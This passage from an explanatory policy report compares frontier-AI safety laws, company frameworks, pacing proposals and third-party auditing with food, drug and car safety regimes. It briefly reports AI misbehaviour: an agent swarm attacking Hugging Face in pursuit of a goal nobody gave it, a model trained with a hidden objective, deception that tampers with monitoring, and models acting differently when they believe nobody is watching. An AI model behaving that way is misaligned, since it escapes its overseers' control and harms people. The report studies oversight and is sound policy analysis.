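2. It picks the steps where it can remove each hazard, known as critical control points. Here they are the pasteurizer and the belt where workers throw out rotten fruit.
3. It sets a limit for each step, such as heating the juice to at least 71°C for six seconds.
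4. It monitors the step. A thermometer records the temperature continuously and a worker checks the chart.
5. It decides in advance what to do when a reading goes wrong. A valve sends underheated juice back, and the company reheats or destroys anything that got past.
6. It verifies that the system works, for example by checking the thermometer against a more accurate one.
7. It keeps the records for inspectors to read.

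Food companies don't set all of their safety limits freely. Under the FDA's juice rule, a company's treatment must cut the most resistant dangerous germ by a factor of 100,000, and the company chooses how. The FDA doesn't approve the company's safety plan before the juice goes on sale, but if an inspector later finds the plan inadequate, the law treats the juice as adulterated. The Agriculture Department can act faster in slaughterhouses because its inspectors are there every day and no meat may leave without their mark.

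Food seems to have become cleaner under these plans, though researchers can't easily separate their effect from other changes. In *Testing for Salmonella in Raw Meat and Poultry Products* (2002), Bonnie Rose and colleagues examined 98,204 government samples from the first three years of the meat rule and found that most kinds of meat carried *Salmonella* less often than in surveys from before the rule. Many plants also installed new antimicrobial washes in those years, which may or may not have been because of the rule. For juice, Travis Minor and Matt Parrett estimated in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (2017) that the plans prevented several hundred illnesses a year.

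The seafood rule shows that a plan does little if nobody enforces it. In 2001, years after the rule took effect, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that fewer than half of seafood firms had systems that met the FDA's requirements.

Plans also seem to work better when backed by a firm public limit. Since 1994 the Agriculture Department has treated any *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef as illegal. Infections with it were 42% lower in 2004 than in the late 1990s, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The department also set targets for *Salmonella*, but it turned out to be unable to enforce them. When it tried to close Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company that had failed the *Salmonella* test three times, a federal appeals court stopped it in 2001, partly because the bacteria could have arrived in the meat the company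 bought. *Salmonella* infections fell by only 8% over the same years. The comparison is rough, since people also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and pets.

### The frontier AI laws

California first tried a general test for AI in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and a California Assembly committee analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its RAISE Act in 2025 but dropped the ban in amendments negotiated with the governor. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three statutes as versions of one template.

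These state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They address catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage, so it fell far below these thresholds.

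The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten matters, including the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to spot models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the statute doesn't say where a threshold should lie. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This makes it much harder to weaken a commitment quietly, as Zhu found companies doing, but a company may still weaken one openly.

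State attorneys general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, but none of the three laws lets an official reject a framework because its thresholds are too high. A juice inspector with the same powers could check that the pasteurizer reached the temperature in the company's plan, but not whether that temperature kills bacteria. The laws may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company that makes fewer specific commitments is less likely to violate them.

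Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in the country (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may see unredacted documents and must examine whether senior staff have real authority over safety. But the audit covers compliance with the statute, so a company with a weak framework could pass if it follows that framework carefully.

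The European Union's AI Act is stricter in several ways. Its duties for the most capable general-purpose models start at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must report serious incidents, and they must test for and reduce "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. The company defines its own tiers of risk, explains why it considers a given level acceptable and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails its criteria. It gives the framework, largely unredacted, to the Commission's AI Office.

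The EU's AI Office, unlike an American attorney general, can judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough under the AI Act, and the European Commission can demand better safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show in some other way that it meets the law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
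|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026; older models August 2027 |
| Size of model | Over 10^26 calculations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Company publishes | Framework and a report on each model | Framework and a report on each model | Framework, a report on each model, audit summary and redacted audit | Summary of training data; safety framework goes mainly to the AI Office |
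| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No yearly audit; the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an official reject the plan? | No | No | No | Yes |

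The maximum European fine for Alphabet, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, would be about $10.5 billion. A state fine of $3 million would hardly affect the decision of the hypothetical company that stood to lose $200 million by waiting three months. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, but these were mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which are separate from the duties on frontier models.

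All of these laws identify dangerous models by computing power, which may already be a poor guide. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The American state laws count every stage of training. If Kaplan's figure does too, most of those models fall outside the laws' definition of a frontier model, although they are among the most capable in the world. The European threshold would cover more of them.

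### What the companies' own limits look like

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble a HACCP plan in outline, with tests for dangerous abilities in place of temperature readings. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind of test for biological weapons, in which people without expert training simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

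OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release such a model once its safeguards are good enough, while a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for weapons when its help to people with low or medium resources would cause additional harm on a severe scale. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models reach set thresholds of capability and risk.

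A crash test has a measurable limit, such as 63 millimetres, but these thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "severe", which the company interprets. The thresholds also don't include a probability. Under FAA guidance for airliners, engineers should show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

The wording of Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research can be hard to apply. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluation group METR spent months inside Anthropic measuring how much AI speeds up the company's work. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. After reading the report alongside the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic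 had already crossed its threshold. A crash test leaves much less room for an outsider and a manufacturer to disagree about whether a car passed, and NHTSA settles any dispute, whereas Anthropic has the final say on whether it has crossed its own threshold.

The companies have moved their limits in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme | Tighter |
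| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to stop | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and safety reviews before some large internal uses | Tighter |
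| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did | Looser |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Announced written safety cases before major training runs | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards | Tighter |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached nearly opposite conclusions about manipulation within six months, and each was free to act on its own conclusion. One of them may have been right, but a food regulator facing the same disagreement would have asked both for evidence and then applied one answer to every company.

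Anthropic made its security change in May 2025, days before it released the first model it held to that level. The newer, tighter limits mostly concern development. Sam Altman said in September that the older frameworks dealt mainly with releasing finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI therefore now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe, before any round of reinforcement learning it expects to make a model much more capable. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

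### Limits agreed among rivals

A company that tightens its own limits can lose ground to one that doesn't, which led Dario Amodei to call for common limits in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun speeding up its own development around the summer, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to them at once. The common standards would include limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and he expected companies to need government help where the law was an obstacle.

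Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea within days, though Musk expected companies to hold back finished capabilities and doubted that research would slow, according to Outlook India. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the industry uses, disagreed that it needed to slow down.

Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body to settle common rules. In 2025 he had suggested pairing an international research centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many industries have standards bodies, and governments often adopt their work. For example, the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, bases its rule for car windows on an engineering standard written by the industry's own committees. Car makers must follow the standard because NHTSA put it into a federal regulation, and NHTSA can replace it. A body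 for AI would need similar public authority behind it, or it would lack the power to enforce its rules, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did in its early years.

OpenAI made the most specific proposal so far. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea as company policy. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Progress past each threshold would require proof of sufficient safeguards, and the first threshold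 would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

The measure would be perplexity, together with other tests. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how far off its predictions are. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki, reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. If this is the usual natural logarithm, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 would give it 47%. These steps look small, but Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they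 will be.

Perplexity is appealing as a safety limit because, like a crash dummy's chest measurement, it is a single number, and it doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous abilities to test for. But Pachocki concedes that laboratories measure it on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from private code that outsiders can't use to check them. He also concedes that perplexity misses gains from later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

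Kaplan's reply on 4 December focused on that last weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor limit. The first was that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. He compared several OpenAI models using their scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, and IT之家 reported the figures.

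| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to the limit. A company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover and which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones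 contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had always wanted other measurements in addition to perplexity. Both also assume that companies will report honest figures. Kaplan's point about gaming is harder to answer, because a car maker can't easily change a crash test result without changing the car. It would help if an outside evaluator could rerun the measurement on texts the company had never seen.

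### Whether rivals may agree at all

Ramos's warning about antitrust law applies directly to these proposals. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal without weighing its benefits. A promise by rival laboratories not to train models past a certain point looks much like such an agreement. Nicholas Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) concluded that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

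Good intentions are a weak defence for an industry that restricts competition in the name of safety. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous.

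The car industry shows why regulators are wary of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would cut exhaust pollution. The companies, which had presented their cooperation as joint research, settled without admitting guilt. According to UA.News, Semafor editor Reed Albergotti has made the point that AI companies could also gain financially from a slowdown, since each new model costs more than the last.

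Several remedies would not need a new statute. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance that they will judge honest safety cooperation by its overall effects, as another article in Lawfare suggests. Companies could also share test methods and incident reports, which would not restrict anyone's output. Altman says that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work, and he is probably right about those activities. A cap on capability is riskier, because even if each company adopted the same published limit separately, a court could still ask whether they had agreed to do so.

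A limit set by statute or regulation would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies do not conspire by obeying the same law. They may also lobby Congress together for such a law.

### Whether it is the companies' choice to make

Even a lawful agreement on industry pacing would not answer Ramos's objection that companies should not decide how much risk a society accepts. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, makes the same objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he argues that the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

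Setting safety limits for food and cars is only partly a technical decision. Engineers can measure how far a chest compresses, but they can't derive from physics how much a country should spend to save a life. The FDA took the juice rule's factor of 100,000 from a committee of outside scientists, then let the public, including juice companies and parents, comment on it before making it law. No comparable process produced the threshold of thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework uses for "severe harm", or the threshold of 50 deaths chosen by state legislatures, though voters can at least remove the legislators.

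The companies mostly accept that society should decide. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that how far AI should surpass people is for society to decide, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Yet they proposed no role for governments, no one to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the limit. Altman argues that companies should do what they can now, because legislation takes time and the models are improving quickly. That is a fair reason to act early but a weaker reason for companies to choose the limit, because early industry standards tend to become law. California's and Illinois's statutes already require developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and the White House accord suggests turning its steps into legislation.

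Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law with five elements, including a limit on the pace of the most capable models. He would let states go beyond the federal rules and have a public authority set the exact thresholds, according to UA.News. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date when he made his proposal, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

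## Who runs the safety tests, and whether the results can be trusted

When Pachocki and Kaplan argued over which number to cap, both relied on figures that AI companies had measured themselves. Drug companies also run their own trials, and car makers crash-test their own cars. But FDA officials review the design of a drug trial before it starts, and NHTSA buys and tests some cars itself. An AI company designs and runs its own tests and decides which outsiders may test its models.

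### How officials check drug and car tests

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA a plan with the dose, the number of patients and what the trial will measure. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial. Before the large late trials, the company and the FDA usually meet to discuss the design, and the agency can agree to it in writing. The company has to name its measure of success in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. When the company applies to sell the drug, it submits data on individual patients. FDA statisticians repeat the analysis, and inspectors visit some of the clinics to check the records.

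Car makers have more freedom in how they test. Ford can use simulations or its own crash tests to check that a car meets Standard 208. But the standard spells out how NHTSA will run the test, and every year the agency buys new cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them, so the maker can't prepare a special one.

Buying the product to test it works less well for AI. Anyone can subscribe to a released model, but Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get no more access than ordinary users, so they test the finished product with its safety filters on. If the model doesn't write a cyberattack when asked, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or the filters stopped it. To find out, they need a version without the filters, which usually only the company can supply.

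### What AI companies let outsiders test

A few private evaluators get early access, on terms that the companies largely set. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to let it examine the Astra model for five business days before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that period, but then got four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the work is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

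Some evaluators publish their full reports. Otherwise the public has to rely on the company's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, which often gives few details of how testers reached their results. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards don't even name the outside evaluators.

Governments also test models, again by agreement with the companies. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Signal and Syntax, *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment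 frontier AI testing*, 2026). The agreements cover testing before and after release, and companies can supply models with reduced safeguards.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that by August the White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack. It followed Trump's June order on early government access. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration has kept the framework confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive".

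The US government used to publish more test results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with results on hacking, biology and software tasks. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. It tests whether models can hack or help make biological and chemical weapons, and whether people could lose control of them. It also tries to break their safeguards. It publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments do, but only part of what it learns.

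No law entitles the British institute to see a model before release. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but in September 2026 Anthropic gave it no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* then relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their next models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A US official said officials wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That is a reasonable concern about a model that can hack, but the request leaves the best-staffed public tester waiting for a far smaller one.

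### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies should state how much confidence their audits deserve. They define four AI Assurance Levels, and at higher levels auditors rely less on the company's word. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, who would gain from more auditing, though the paper openly describes what auditors can't yet do. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and its dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment starting soon.

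| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost | When possible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters switched off if needed; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
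| 3. High | Years | All models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus surprise inspections and checks of the computer hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

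At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could confirm that it had repeated the company's own tests and that managers had followed the release rules. Level 4 would suit an arms control treaty, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it for checking an agreement between the United States and China. They want level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones.

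They insist on auditing the whole company because a favorable report on one model can mislead. The public version may be well controlled while staff use another version with wider permissions. An audit of only OpenAI's released products would have missed the unreleased agent that attacked Hugging Face.

In December 2025, according to the paper, only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. The paper counted the nonprofit METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. Outside evaluators' access has improved since then. METR has spent months inside Anthropic, and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September 2026 will come from the consulting firm Accenture.

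Accenture also has a business deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and NPR noted that neither firm's press release mentioned the possible conflict. An evaluator with all the access it needs can still have reasons not to report what it finds, so Brundage and colleagues would require, from level 3 up, that someone other than the audited company pays the auditor.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

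The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with textile mills and other factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 the most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many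 auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have audits and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
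- Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

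| Near the end of year 2 | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that range when the colleges measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported illegal dust levels in 7% of their readings, and the colleges found them in 59%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the central fund paid it. So the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the new scheme.

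About six months after the last audits, the researchers themselves measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for being slightly over a limit, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

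Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that, per plant, the reform cost $1,300 and brought $7,300 in benefits. They could not separate the effects of random assignment, central pay and rechecking, because they introduced all three together. The bonus seems to have helped on its own, since reported pollution under the new rules jumped just when the bonus began. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the recheckers began to collude with auditors.

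### Assigning evaluators to AI companies

The Gujarat results support proposals to assign AI evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't yet recommend any of these options because there is little evidence on how they work.

Paying AI evaluators from a common fund would remove only part of their dependence on AI companies. METR says it takes no payment from these companies, but it discloses that its access to unreleased models and free use of their products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An AI company can withhold its model from a strict evaluator, just as the factories in Gujarat could withhold money from a strict auditor. Random assignment would address this problem better, because a company couldn't replace a critical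 evaluator with a gentler one. But it works only if the company must give whichever evaluator is assigned access to the model and enough time to test it.

Rechecking results would be harder for AI than for factory pollution. A second team in Gujarat could sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar result. AI evaluators have to find ways to bring out a model's abilities, and two honest teams can get different results because one is better at it. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests on the same version of the model, which would expose invented or selectively reported results.

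Evaluators can also be tested on problems with known answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found it, and the team that could only chat with the model did not. A fund could set similar exercises and pay a bonus to the teams that do well.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world. Many specialize, so a lottery among those who can assess biological weapons risks might have just a few entrants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That surely applies to frontier AI, so a panel might assign each company a team for three years, then replace it with another.

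Cost is a smaller obstacle. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Level 2 audits of ten companies would cost about $10 million a year, which is equal to CAISI's whole budget.

More honest reports may change little if nobody acts on them. The Gujarat plants that reduced their pollution were the ones at real risk of losing their electricity, and no American agency can threaten an AI company with a comparable penalty if its model fails a safety test.

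### Public or private testers

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that private auditing would avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. The state would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, through a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to supervise auditors after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron.

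The pay gap supports their point about hiring. A federal scientist on the standard pay scale earns less than $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. But the British institute shows that a government can build a capable team if it makes the effort. Its technical staff outnumber all the employees of METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known private evaluators, combined.

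Government testers have an advantage where the dangerous knowledge is secret. Judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear device would work requires knowing how weapons are made, and most people who know that have security clearances. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for this kind of advice since 2024. A private tester without clearances can check whether a model repeats what is in textbooks, but not whether it has worked out something classified.

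Both kinds of tester have trouble with independence. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with staff from AI companies and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in the safety of nuclear and other critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths.

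Government testers depend on politicians. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Three senior CAISI officials were to move there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre had stopped publishing before the reported move, so it is harder to tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

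State supervision of private auditors doesn't guarantee honest results either. Before the experiment, Gujarat already certified its private auditors, limited how long they could serve a client and penalized them for lying. The system failed because the plants still chose and paid the auditors, and nobody checked the readings. Public bodies might be most useful checking private auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did. A government institute that reran a random fifth of private evaluators' tests would need far fewer staff than one that tested every model itself.

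### Why a safety test is not a crash test

Even an honest test is useful only if it predicts how the product will behave after sale. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI tests can't do this and that governments are wrong to treat them like crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to do so at lower speeds, because they know how speed, weight and structure affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model answers as it does. A model might refuse one dangerous request and obey the next, without anyone knowing which details made the difference.

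Small changes in how a request is phrased can change a model's safety score. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from AIRBench, a benchmark that draws on government rules and company policies, and wrote each one in 20 ways, with small changes of wording, punctuation or capital letters. They put these to 11 models and had another AI model grade the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the phrasing, and for one it varied by 20. Some models refused a question about suicide or drug smuggling in one form and answered it in another.

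The experiment covered models with open weights, most of them small even for 2025. It did not cover the leading commercial systems, which often have separate filters. Some of the variation was also due to chance. For the typical model, about a quarter of the pairs of phrasings that the researchers compared gave significantly different results. The findings are good evidence against trusting a score from a single phrasing, but weaker evidence against testing in general, since a tester could use many phrasings and report the worst result.

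Crash tests also predict less than the comparison suggests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing cars by crashing only the outer quarter of the front into a barrier. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested, only three were rated acceptable or better, although the group had generally done well in older tests. Makers then strengthened their cars. But in 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. Car makers, like AI developers, sometimes improve only what a test measures. The difference is that engineers could see why the cars had failed and predict which others would.

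The comparison with crash tests also fails in different ways for tests of ability and tests of behaviour. A test of ability checks whether a model can do something, such as break into a server. Success proves that it can, but failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor instructions. A test of behaviour checks whether the model will do something, such as deceive its user, and the result may depend on whether the model's inputs suggest that it is being watched. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that people are "losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is monitoring or controlling them.

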